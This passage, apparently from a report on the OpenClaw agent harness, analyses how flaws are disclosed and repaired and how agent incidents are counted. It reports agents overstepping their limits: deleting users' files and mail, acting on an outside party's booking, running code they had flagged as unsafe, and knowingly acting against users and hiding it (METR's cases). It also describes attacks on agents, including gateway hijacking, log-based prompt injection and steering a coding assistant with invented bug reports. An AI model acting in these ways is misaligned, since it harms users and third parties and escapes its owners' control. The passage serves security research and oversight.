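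## How flaws are found, reported and repaired

ClawHub can withdraw a malicious skill from its marketplace in one step, but a flaw in the harness stays on every computer that runs the affected version until the owner installs a repair. Before a repair is available, someone has to notice the flaw, convince OpenClaw's developers that it is real and wait for them to change the code, so the developers control only part of the delay.

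### From first notice to a protected user

In February 2026 the company Oasis Security reported the flaw that let a website guess the gateway's password, and named it ClawJacked. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) explains that the gateway did not limit the number of guesses from the local computer. After a correct guess, it also accepted the website's script as a trusted device without asking the user. A flaw like this usually goes through six stages:

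1. Someone discovers it.
2. The finder reports it privately, so that the developers can repair it before attackers hear of it. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure.
3. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project's code, reproduces the attack and decides whether it breaks a rule that the harness is supposed to enforce.
4. The developers repair the code and release a new version.
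5. They publish an advisory, and an authorised organisation assigns a CVE number.
6. Users install the new version.

OpenClaw released a fix for ClawJacked on 26 February, less than 24 hours after it received the report. Oasis published its account the same week, so users who updated once a month could have been exposed for weeks to an attack that anyone could read about.

A day is far quicker than the project requires of itself. OpenClaw has published these target times:

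| Severity | First reply | Decision on the report | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 24 hours | 48 hours | 7 days |
| High | 48 hours | 5 days | 30 days |
| Medium | 5 days | 14 days | 90 days |
| Low | 14 days | 30 days | Best effort |

These are intentions and do not show how often the maintainers carry them out. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found Moltbook's open database, runs the programme.

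OpenClaw's maintainers give reports lower priority unless they include steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence of its impact and advice on repairing it. OpenClaw introduced this rule to filter out reports generated by automated scanners. It also makes reporting harder for ordinary users such as Anna, who could show that her folder of scans had disappeared but could hardly propose a change to the code.

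### What each route can reveal

| Route | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A user notices damage | Harm that really happened, including agent errors | The cause, and thefts that leave everything in place |
| Public issue report | Problems that other users can confirm | A chance to repair the flaw before attackers read about it |
| Source-code review | Flaws that nobody has triggered yet | The model's behaviour and users' settings |
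| Automated scanning | Familiar mistakes anywhere in the code | Whether a suspicious passage is really dangerous |
| Penetration test | Whether an attack works on a running system | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Commissioned audit | Confirmed flaws, with the developers' help | Mistakes in code written afterwards |

Users discovered nearly all the deletions and unwanted actions described earlier, either because files were missing or because an agent reported what it had done. No code scanner would have found Summer Yue's problem, since the harness worked as its programmers intended. But Anna would see no sign that a stranger had copied the file with her keys, because the original would still be there.

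Reading the source code can reveal such a weakness before anyone exploits it, but OpenClaw's code changes too quickly for people to read all of it. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* reports more than 80,000 commits, or recorded changes, by 26 August 2026, about 290 a day since the first version. OpenClaw's security programme planned to review the whole codebase manually within 12 weeks. At 290 commits a day, developers would have made about 24,000 more changes in that time.

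Automated scanners can keep up, but many of them look for the wrong things. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*, the security vendor Endor Labs argues that scanners designed for web applications cannot trace a value from the model's output into a tool. Endor has a commercial interest in this claim, but a flaw in OpenClaw's logging supports it. According to The Hacker News, outsiders could connect to an exposed gateway and write text of their choice into its log. Such text does little harm in most programs, but OpenClaw's agent reads its own logs when it troubleshoots, so the text could become a prompt injection. To detect this danger, a scanner would have to take into account that the agent reads the log.

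According to the *security audit command reference*, OpenClaw's built-in security audit checks the user's settings and file permissions but does not look for vulnerabilities in the source code.

### What penetration testers can learn from a running system

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two proprietary agent products. They had the first product's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and an isolated copy to attack. They first chose two attackers to imitate, one who could only open bug reports and one who could also change the project's code. The testers tried to slip bad changes into software projects, steal confidential data and run commands on the company's servers. For the second product, they did not imitate customers who deliberately build a malicious agent, because the platform lets customers build what they like.

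The tests revealed behaviour that someone reading the code would probably have missed. When the error described in a bug report did not match the project's code, the first assistant often treated the report as correct. A stranger could therefore report an invented error, get the assistant to change its working copy of the code to match, and so influence the repair it proposed. The assistant also replied in detail when an attack failed, and anyone could use it on their own project, so an attacker could practise there until an attack worked.

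In the second product, the model identified a program the testers had requested as potentially unsafe, but wrote and ran it anyway. The testers could also run code through a debugging page that bypassed the model, so a more cautious model would not have prevented this.

After the tests, the team asked the developers which protections they had relied on. The first product's list of permitted commands, for example, came largely from the commands its agents had often used in benchmark tests. The developers had in effect chosen commands because they were useful, then removed those that looked dangerous. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that neither such lists nor a user's approval is a reliable security boundary. They compare an agent to an insider whom outsiders can control.

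A test result applies to the configuration tested. OpenClaw objects that the two-week experiment by Shapira and colleagues ran agents with disabled guardrails, broad command-line access and no sandbox. The paper has since acknowledged the disabled guardrails. The objection is fair but limited, because an ordinary installation also leaves the sandbox off. The project's documents are inconsistent about the other main restriction, which is on running commands. Its security programme describes a default that refuses unlisted commands unless the user approves them, whereas its trust model describes running commands for a single trusted operator without asking first.

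### How a test can approve a flaw

Developers also write automated tests, small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with what the developer expected. These tests catch accidental changes well, but they cannot detect a mistake in the developer's expectation.

The Nextcloud Talk adapter accepted display names on purpose because they are convenient. A test of that feature would send a message from an account with the display name "alice", which is on the allowlist, and expect the harness to accept it. The flawed adapter passes this test, but it would also accept a message from Ben after he had changed his display name to "alice". A developer who regarded the name as proof of identity would not think to test that. Repairing the flaw makes the original test fail, so the repair looks like a mistake. The developers have to replace that test with one in which Ben uses Alice's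 name and the harness must refuse him.

When OpenClaw's developers repair a flaw, they now consider writing a rule that recognises the same pattern in code, to stop the mistake from returning. They hope to catch close variants too. According to the project's security roadmap, 148 such rules run automatically on every proposed change. Philip Garabandic, working outside the project, used a tool based on much the same idea to find the name flaws in five adapters.

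The project keeps the rules narrow because developers start to ignore a tool that raises many false alarms. That is sensible, but a narrow rule finds only code that resembles a known flaw, so it would not have caught the first adapter that trusted a display name.

### Three waves of advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues divide the 470 OpenClaw advisories into three waves. The daily rates follow from their dates:

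| Period in 2026 | Days | Advisories | Advisories per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 17 | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 12 | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 46 | 247 | 5.4 |

The rate at which flaws are found in OpenClaw depends on how many people are looking as well as on how many flaws the code has, so the rise in late February and the later fall don't necessarily mean that the code became much worse and then recovered. If a program has *N* undiscovered flaws, and one researcher has a chance *d* of finding any particular one in a day, then *h* researchers find about *N* × *h* × *d* flaws a day.

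The rate rose by a factor of 2.9 between the first two periods, probably because more people were looking for flaws with better tools. OpenClaw had just become one of the most popular projects on GitHub, and Steinberger's own explanation is that "every CVE against OpenClaw is a career trophy". The number of flaws in the code is unlikely to have tripled in a fortnight, even in a project that changed this fast.

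The advisories also shifted to other parts of the program. The command filter accounted for 46 of the 190 advisories in the paper's February snapshot, more than any other part, but only 31 of the next 280. The filter may have improved, or researchers may have found the gateway and the adapters more rewarding.

The first wave probably came from several people or groups working separately, although the paper calls it a coordinated audit. AISLE, a company whose AI system searches code for flaws, found 15 of the 73 and described itself as the largest single source, so the other 58 must have come from several others.

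The rates also depend on how fast the maintainers work. According to OpenClaw, the project had received 1,309 reports by 30 April and published 535 of them as advisories. The paper's 470 are almost certainly published advisories too, so their dates show when the maintainers finished with a report, not when someone found the flaw. Part of the peak in late February may come from the maintainers clearing a backlog. Suwansathit and colleagues note that developers were still merging repairs from the first wave when the second began.

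### Why most reports were rejected

The maintainers closed 746 of the 1,309 reports (57%) as invalid, including 95 of the 109 (87%) that claimed critical severity. Steinberger rejects reasoning such as "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE", which treats the program's intended function, running commands, as a remote code execution (RCE) flaw.

These percentages come from OpenClaw, the project that the reports criticise. OpenClaw judges the reports by its own trust model, under which a successful prompt injection alone does not count as a vulnerability. Some of the 746 may therefore describe real dangers that OpenClaw does not consider its responsibility. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a similar problem. They stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 after receiving many that sounded technical but contained nothing an attacker could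 use.

Even a worthless report takes time to check. Steinberger writes that fifteen reports a day broke the old process, in which a maintainer dropped everything for each one. If each report takes two hours to check, fifteen take 30 hours, almost a full day's work for four people. Most OpenClaw maintainers have other jobs. A report of a genuine flaw can wait behind a dozen false ones that people may have written in minutes with an AI model.

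OpenClaw responded by writing down what it considers a violation, so that maintainers could close bad reports by citing a rule. It also added automatic sorting. A clear rule speeds up decisions, though it can make it easier to dismiss a report that does not fit the expected categories.

### From 512 findings to 24 confirmed flaws

Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* reports that a security audit in late January 2026 identified 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, eight of them critical, but does not name the auditor. The numbers match those in a public issue in the project's repository, which contains the output of Argus, a combination of automated scanners and AI.

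Calling all 512 findings "vulnerabilities" overstated what the scanners had found. A later community review, which used AI models, examined the eight critical findings and concluded that none was exploitable as described. The scanners had matched suspicious patterns without checking whether other parts of the code protected against them. The remaining 504 findings seem never to have had a comparable public check, so the number of confirmed flaws among the 512 is unknown.

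A scanner can raise hundreds of false alarms about a program that also has serious flaws. That same January, depthfirst found the control-page flaw in this program.

The security company Trail of Bits did its audit as part of a programme for open-source projects that OpenAI runs with several partners. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, each engagement begins with a consultation with the maintainers. AI models help search the code, and security engineers review the results before the maintainers see them. The engineers then work with the project on patches and tests.

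ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own recap, reports that Trail of Bits used OpenAI's Codex in its search for flaws in OpenClaw and that its experts confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, recorded in 27 private advisories. Two were of high severity, 16 medium and six low.

Human review mattered because the models report far more possible flaws than real ones. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a "firehose" of findings in which real vulnerabilities are mixed with plausible false ones. The company reported hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the programme's first week. The auditors, rather than volunteers, checked the findings. In Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, one maintainer recalls that the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days in a project that had already had an audit and many AI-generated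 reports. A company chooses which testimonials to display, so this is probably one of the better results.

The fall from 512 to 24 is a poor measure of how much OpenClaw improved, because Argus counted raw alarms and Trail of Bits counted flaws that people had confirmed. A fair comparison would require the number of candidates that the engineers rejected, or a similar review of all 512 alarms.

The absence of critical findings is better evidence of progress, because experts examined the program after months of repairs. But OpenAI is not a neutral sponsor, since it supports the OpenClaw Foundation, employs Steinberger and supplied the AI tools for the audit. Trail of Bits is a separate company with a reputation to protect, so it is unlikely to have concealed a critical flaw, but its auditors may not have looked everywhere.

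### Permissions revoked during a running task

Several of the audit's findings resembled flaws from the spring. Permissions did not always carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next. The harness sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, and sometimes checked one resource but then used another.

The audit also found a problem specific to programs that work for hours. Suppose Anna shares an agent with Ben for a project. At six in the evening, he asks it to send him a summary of each document in the project's archive. The harness checks that Ben has access and starts the task. At seven, Anna removes him from the project. If the harness checked his permission only at the start, the agent will keep sending him summaries until it finishes at midnight.

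An ordinary web page answers a request in a fraction of a second, so its programmers can usually check permission once, but an agent needs to check again before each action. ClawBeat summarises the lesson as a need for dynamic permission checks, so that withdrawing permission takes effect immediately, even on tasks already under way.

This flaw is a slower version of the swapped file in the sandbox, so exploiting it doesn't require precise timing. Repeated checks can also cause problems, because a task that loses its permission halfway may leave files half sorted or send only some of its messages. The harness then has to tell the owner where the task stopped.

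OpenClaw put the repairs into version 2026.8.1 and into version 2026.7.33 of its long-term release, so users who had chosen that slower series for its stability could get the repairs without moving to the newest version.

### Repairs that arrive before their CVE numbers

OpenClaw's developers can release a repair within a day, but the flaw's CVE record may take much longer to appear. The delay matters most to organisations with many computers, because their security software typically checks installed programs against the CVE catalogue and can miss a flaw that has no CVE number yet.

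OpenClaw version 2026.2.12 fixed a flaw that leaked information through small differences in response time. That version was out by 14 February, when the next one was released. The flaw's record in GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, dates from early March, about three weeks later.

Other records suggest longer gaps. According to GCVE, on 23 March the US agency CISA added its assessment of a flaw repaired in OpenClaw version 2026.2.22, and on 29 April it added one for a flaw repaired in version 2026.3.28. OpenClaw's version numbers roughly follow the calendar, so both assessments came about a month after the repair. The flaws' CVE numbers may have appeared somewhat earlier. CISA listed no known exploitation of either flaw.

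The company VulnCheck assigned all three numbers. GCVE's scorecard for VulnCheck covers 7,140 records in 180 days, or about 40 a day, across OpenClaw and other products. Some flaws became public before they had a number. Three of the six that Endor Labs described on 18 February had only a GitHub advisory identifier.

ClawHub's *Security* explains that, by default, the marketplace does not publicly disclose flaws in its hosted service. ClawHub repairs the service for everyone at once, so users have nothing to install. But they may never learn that a flaw existed, and counts of OpenClaw advisories can miss these flaws.

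### How long users wait to update

A repair protects only the users who install it. For open-source software, releasing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the code before and after the change, as Suwansathit and colleagues did.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how quickly OpenClaw's users update. In February, researchers classed 38% of exposed copies as vulnerable, which suggests that many owners were running old versions. But people who leave a gateway open to the internet may also be slower than others to update, so the figure is a poor guide to users in general.

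The last stage matters because users may be slow to install the repair. Suppose that each week half of the users who still have the flaw install the repair. After four weeks, one in sixteen would still be vulnerable, or 2,500 of 40,000 copies. The average user would take about two weeks to do so, so halving the developers' 24 hours would barely reduce the total delay.

Users can have good reasons to delay updating. OpenClaw has published blog posts about a "rough week" around two releases in late April and an interview about why updates were hard to get right. Someone whose agent stopped working after one update will hesitate before installing the next, particularly when a new version appears every two days. The project has since worked on updates that keep agents working, and introduced the long-term series for people who want fewer changes. These measures may protect more users than repairing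 flaws faster would.

Warnings from outside the project can also prompt people to update. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) appeared on 4 February, within a week of the repair for the control-page flaw. Western Australia's government security centre (WASOC) published *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) in March. The centre listed six CVE numbers, told administrators to apply the vendor's repairs and said it had received no reports of exploitation on the state government's networks.

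The Australian notice also shows how a warning can go out of date. It listed versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. An administrator who treated 2026.1.29 as the safe minimum would still have been exposed to ClawJacked, which OpenClaw did not fix until version 2026.2.25.

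## How frequent and how severe the failures are

Researchers counted agent failures in several ways during 2026, but none of their counts is a rate. An administrator can look up which version of OpenClaw fixed a flaw, but not how likely an agent is to delete her files this year or how likely a stranger is to take it over.

### What a rate requires

Calculating a failure rate requires a definition of the event, a count of the events that meet it, and a denominator, which is the number of users, hours or actions in which the event could have happened. For example, a count of forty reported deletions has to be divided by the number of users and the number of months to give a rate in deletions per user per month.

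The same failures sound far worse when counted per user than when counted per action. If an agent takes 200 actions a day for each of 1,000 users over 30 days, and one user loses a folder, the rate is one loss per 1,000 users per month, or one per six million actions. Someone deciding whether to install the agent needs the per-user figure.

OpenClaw's failure rate can't be calculated, because neither its GitHub stars nor its count of "new claws" shows how many people use it.

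The count is also incomplete, because only some failures become public. If *C* is the number of published cases, *s* the share of cases that get published and *E* the number of users, the true rate is

*C* / (*s* × *E*).

Twenty published reports of deletions in a year could reflect deletion rates that differ by a factor of 40. If one deletion in 50 becomes public and 500,000 people use the agent, there were 1,000 deletions, or one for every 500 users. If one in five becomes public and two million people use it, there were 100 deletions, or one for every 20,000 users.

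### Advisories by part of the harness

The most thorough count for OpenClaw covers flaws, whether or not anyone exploited them. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories published up to 15 April 2026 by the part of the system where the unsafe operation happened.

| Part | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 77 | 16.4% |
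| Tool dispatch (passing tool calls to the tools) | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | 11 | 2.3% |
| Operating system, model provider, links between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the largest number of serious flaws, with 7 advisories rated Critical and 47 rated High, and the researchers call it the riskiest part of the system. It had more serious flaws mostly because it had more advisories overall. About 45% of its advisories were High or Critical, close to the 41% at the sandbox boundary (2 Critical and 14 High).

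The table counts each advisory once, however many people it affects. The critical Nextcloud Talk flaw affected only operators who had installed an optional plugin, while a medium-severity flaw in the gateway can affect nearly everyone.

The paper's detailed chapters still use a February snapshot of 190 advisories. It includes 35 advisories about channels and 40 about the gateway, 13 of them rated High. The 13 channel flaws involving changeable names made up 37% of the channel advisories in that snapshot. Dividing them by the 119 channel advisories in the April table gives 11%, which is right only if nobody reported another such flaw after February.

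### What OpenClaw's users reported

Akhond and colleagues, of York University in Canada, looked for problems that users and developers had reported publicly. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, from January to July 2026, and 358 issues with a security label from OpenClaw's GitHub repository.

Two language models first screened the posts, prompted to flag anything that might be relevant. The researchers read the 1,218 posts that both models flagged and kept 162 that described a concrete security concern. They also checked the 358 GitHub issues manually and kept 180.

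To test the filter, the researchers read 200 randomly chosen posts that both models had rejected and found none that belonged in the study. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of such posts could still be relevant. If that rate applied to all the roughly 23,800 posts the filter removed, the study could have missed up to about 350 relevant posts, twice as many as it kept. The researchers therefore treat their counts as lower bounds.

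Two annotators assessed each item separately, and a third person settled any differences. Across the posts, the issues and 543 pieces of advice from Reddit comments, the two agreed exactly on 96.6% of items. The researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The study's values were between 0.875 and 0.920, which is high. The annotators therefore read the reports in much the same way, but this does not make the reports true. The published figures also cover only the items that the study kept, so they leave out any disagreements about the 1,056 posts rejected by hand.

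The annotators gave the reports 521 labels from a public list of types of software weakness, and grouped them into eight categories.

| Category | Labels | Share | Typical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% | Weak logins, or permissions that are too broad |
| Exposure | 96 | 18.4% | Private data in the wrong hands |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | Outside text that affects the model or a command |
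| Execution | 61 | 11.7% | Untrusted skills and other software |
| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | Poorly protected keys |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | Interfaces open to the internet |
| Resources | 18 | 3.5% | Loops and runaway costs |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | Missing logs or approvals |

These are shares of labels, and a single report can have several. One post about an insecure installation received five. Reddit posts averaged two labels each and GitHub issues about one, so Reddit supplied 47% of the reports but 63% of the labels.

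A label also does not mean that the researchers confirmed a flaw. In one post, a user complains that OpenClaw sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Two other posts describe no harm to the people who wrote them: one passes on the news that a scan had found more than 900 exposed gateways, and the other warns of what a malicious email "could" do.

Of the 25,000 forum posts, 162 (0.65%) describe a security concern. This percentage doesn't measure the share of users who had an incident, because some users post many times and others never post. It would also fall if people posted more about clever uses of OpenClaw, even if users were no safer.

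### Injection in user reports and in advisories

Injection accounts for 16.7% of the York labels, but only 2.3% of the advisories concern the context window, where prompt injection takes effect. This difference is not enough to conclude that the maintainers overlooked most of the problem or that Reddit users imagined it.

The biggest reason is probably that OpenClaw closes reports that show only a successful prompt injection, whereas users can still describe a hijacked agent on Reddit. If the attack also got past another defence, the advisory may appear under the part of the harness that failed, such as the command policy, rather than under the context window.

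The two categories also cover different problems. The most common label in the York study's injection group was improper input validation, an old, general weakness that includes ordinary programming errors. According to Akhond and colleagues, Reddit users wrote mainly about prompt injection, while GitHub issues more often concerned missing checks on input. Users therefore reported prompt injection itself less than 16.7% of the time.

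Agent errors are even harder to find in either count. Suwansathit and colleagues deliberately excluded them. The York categories cover runaway loops, under resources, but not cases where an agent with permission to delete mail deletes the wrong messages.

### What the incident databases contain

Public incident databases include agent errors. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) compares three of them: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. All three rely on news reports, but they define harm and incidents differently.

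The totals depend heavily on these definitions. In June 2026 the AI Incident Database had 1,505 records and AIAAIC had 2,249. The OECD's monitor lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards. A hazard is something that could have caused harm. The monitor's entries include *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and a lawsuit over data used to train ChatGPT. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the number of incidents could still have risen if other AI news increased faster.

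The PocketOS entry is about a coding agent that deleted a rental-software company's live database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The AI Incident Database also lists this event, so adding the databases' totals would count it twice.

Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. He put 11 of them in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. That group includes the incident involving Summer Yue's inbox, but also ransomware and a phishing operation, so 11 is not a count of personal agent failures.

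Atherton had counted 108 new incidents for the three months to the end of January. The 37% increase does not show that harm rose by that much. He says the later batch includes many incidents from Kosovo because he chose to search the local press there. It also includes old events, and the most recent ones are always missing. Yue's case happened on 23 February but was added to the database in May at the earliest. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* dates the deletion of Matt Shumer's files to 10 July, but the entry came too late for the roundup.

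Personal agents are also a small part of what these databases cover. According to TechRound (2026), 179 of the 346 incidents recorded for 2025 involved deepfakes.

Two research teams have tried to separate agent incidents from other AI incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found 695 agent incidents in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. In 242 of them the agent took the lead, and in the other 453 a person was involved at each step. The paper's definition of an agent is broad enough to include Alexa, companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot.

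In a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 excluded records, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the study missed about 228 incidents, or roughly a quarter of all the relevant ones in the two databases.

The databases themselves miss even more incidents. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, AIAAIC had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16, with only six in both. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, gives an estimated total of 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53. The two databases together had 30 of these. The true total is probably higher, because both databases rely on the press and so tend to include the same well-publicised cases. Even that total would include only incidents that somebody had made public.

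### How collection shapes the share of harmful cases

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built a collection of incidents specifically involving agents. They gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and had 487 records after merging duplicates. For each record, they noted how the incident became public and whether it harmed a real person or organisation. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

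| How the case became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Harm occurred in 95% of the registry's 92 failures without an attacker. This is not the probability that an agent error causes harm, because people rarely publish accounts of near misses, such as an agent almost deleting a folder, and most never reach the registry. The 92 failures also include self-driving vehicles and other physical systems. Only 38 involve generative AI that took actions itself, and 34 of those caused harm.

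The overall share of harmful cases depends heavily on who publishes the records. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved real harm. The share rose to 31% when Kumar and colleagues excluded one prolific security researcher's website, and to 40% when they excluded the ten largest sources.

Because of the same problem, comparing the registry's fully autonomous systems with those that asked for approval cannot show how much approval prompts reduce harm. Real harm occurred in 54% of cases in the first group and 8% in the second, but the second group consists almost entirely of disclosed flaws and demonstrations, which seldom harm anyone, and includes only two cases from everyday use.

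Kumar and colleagues compare their registry to NASA's system for voluntary reports of aviation problems. NASA warns that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often such problems happen, but they are still valuable because they show how things go wrong. Aviation authorities separately record how many flights take place. Personal agents have an early reporting system but no comparable count of how often they are used.

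| Data | Event counted | Count | Missing for a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw advisories | A published flaw | 470 | Attacks, victims and users |
| York study | A post or issue about a security concern | 342 | Confirmed events and users |
| AI Incident Database, agent and cybersecurity group, May–July | An incident added to the database | 11 | Unreported cases and agents in use |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard in the news | About 19,565 | A separate agent count and a denominator |
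| Carnegie Mellon study by Wang, Zhu and colleagues | A publicised failure with the agent in the lead | 242 | Unreported cases and agents in use |
| Agent Incident Registry | A publicised failure without an attacker | 92 | Near misses and agents in use |

### What developers could count

The companies that run the models can more easily calculate a failure rate, since every request passes through their computers. For instance, OpenAI could divide confirmed deletions by the number of Codex sessions, but it has said only that there were "a handful" of deletions after the release of GPT-5.6. No developer seems to have published a rate of harmful actions per session, user or tool call in ordinary use.

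AI companies are selective about what they publish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, two from anonymous companies, and 24 from public documents. Of those 24, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.

How often a company appears in such a list depends on how much it publishes about its models' failures, so the list is poor evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR also cautions that companies may have missed or not reported much worse cases.

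### Evidence of attacks on OpenClaw users

The registry has 92 cases of attackers harming people through AI agents, and the malicious skills on ClawHub delivered real malware. There is much weaker evidence that anyone has exploited a flaw in OpenClaw's own code against a real user.

For many CVEs, CISA notes whether it knows of any exploitation. GCVE (2026) lists a flaw that let certain shell options get past the command filter. CISA rated its potential impact as total and its exploitation as "none". GCVE also lists exploitation as "none" for a flaw that let a logged-in operator read files that should have been off-limits. For a third flaw, in how the gateway handled file paths, GCVE lists only a proof of concept.

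These entries are less reassuring than they seem. CISA assessed the first flaw on 12 June, one day after its CVE record appeared, and the second within three days. Neither assessment would reflect an attack in July unless CISA later revised it. CISA also keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Public trackers that compare it with OpenClaw's CVEs list no matches, but CISA may never learn of an attack on someone's home computer.

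Some authors have claimed more than their evidence supports. Zheng and colleagues write that the control-page flaw has already led to actual incidents, and describe attackers encrypting a victim's disk and stealing credentials. They name no victim and cite only the entry for the flaw in a vulnerability database. CISA's February assessment of that flaw listed a proof of concept but no attacks.

Zheng and colleagues give a more specific account of an attack through Axios, a JavaScript library that OpenClaw installations used. Attackers stole a maintainer's publishing credentials and released a version that installed a remote-control program. They used a flaw in how the library was distributed, not in OpenClaw. The researchers report that a security company detected traces of the malicious code running on computers, but they do not give the number of victims.

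### Why CVSS cannot score a deleted inbox

CVSS scores how bad a flaw would be if someone attacked it. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable program, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

exploitability = 8.22 × *V* × *X* × *P* × *U*

*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each can be none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56). The other four values depend on where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, which privileges they need and whether a user has to take some action.

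vuln.today, a site that collects vulnerability records, gives an example from ClawHub. Several accounts acting together could affect which skills the catalogue displayed. An independent assessment found no loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and a high loss of availability. This gives an impact of 4.217 and an exploitability of 2.835, so the total of 7.052 rounds up to 7.1. The vendor had scored the same flaw at 8.7 under the newer version 4.0, partly because it assumed that an attacker could also read confidential data.

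The site also lists an EPSS value of 0.3% for this flaw, which is a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. A flaw can therefore be rated severe and still be unlikely to be attacked.

CVSS cannot score the incident with Yue's inbox because all four values in the second formula describe an attacker, and no attacker was involved. The agent already had permission to delete her mail, so it broke no rule that the harness enforced. There is also no vulnerable version to list in an advisory. Even the impact formula would be little help, since its highest value for lost data is the same whether the loss is a folder of old newsletters or ten years of tax papers.

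METR's scale does not fill this gap because it leaves out honest mistakes, including ones that caused some of the largest file losses. It grades how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it concealed, which is useful for detecting agents that evade human control.

### Four questions about severity

A more useful description of an agent's failure would cover whether anyone can reverse the damage, how far it reached, whom it harmed, and how long they took to notice. Three of the earlier cases show why these questions need separate answers.

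| | Yue's inbox | September file deletion | Gym waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Probably good for messages in the trash or archive | Poor, because the local version history was damaged too | The agent could not undo it, though the gym perhaps could |
| Reach | One mailbox | 48,218 live files on one computer | Another organisation's booking system |
| People affected | Yue | The developer | A gym member who had never used the agent |
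| Time to detection | While it was happening | Soon after the 103-second deletion | Andrew learned of it in the same conversation; nobody knows when the member did |

The September deletion destroyed the most data of the three cases. The gym case involved only one place on a list, but the person who lost it had not accepted any risk and could not have stopped the agent. Yue's case received the most attention and may have been the easiest to repair.

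Four short answers are more informative than a single total score, although they make it harder to rank hundreds of incidents. To score the answers and add them up, someone would have to decide how many lost files equal one harmed stranger, and readers couldn't see that decision in the total.

The bigger difficulty is that the records often lack the information needed to judge severity. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that neither of their databases records whether anyone could undo an outcome or who was harmed. Kumar and colleagues wanted to include reversibility in their registry but found too little information about it in the sources.

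Accounts of Yue's case disagree on whether her emails were permanently deleted. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 of them. The AI Incident Database's title for the case uses the weaker wording "reportedly tried to delete", and earlier press reports describe messages in the trash or archive. Without confirmation from Yue, one dataset could count the case as a permanent loss and another as a near miss.

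### Does publicity exaggerate the problem?

Who reports a failure affects how widely it becomes known. Yue's story spread because she works on AI alignment, and Shumer's because he is a well-known investor. A less prominent user who lost the same files might get little attention. Security companies also gain customers by publishing flaws. Some of the most popular stories rest on a single user's account that nobody has checked.

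The databases reduce overcounting by merging reports of the same event. The AI Incident Database has 12 press reports on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and four on Shumer's files, but counts each event as one incident. Merging does not remove false or embellished stories, or account for the forum users whom no journalist contacted.

Before a failure enters a database, someone has to notice it, attribute it to the agent, tell others, and attract a reporter's interest. If these steps have probabilities of 90%, 80%, 50% and 30% for a severe failure, such as a wiped disk, the chance that it gets recorded is 10.8%. For a minor failure, such as a misfiled email, the probabilities might be 50%, 50%, 10% and 10%, which gives a 0.25% chance.

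If there were 100 minor failures for every severe one, severe failures would make up 1% of all failures but about 30% of those in the database. The database would also miss nearly 90% of the severe failures and almost all of the minor ones. Publicity can therefore make the typical failure look much worse than it is, while the recorded total is still far too low.

The percentages in this example are invented, but the direction seems right for agent errors. Many victims have reasons not to report them, such as embarrassment or, in one of the Codex cases, missing logs. Others never learn that an agent was involved. The gym member may have assumed the website had made a mistake, and someone whose keys were copied from an exposed computer may blame the theft on something else.

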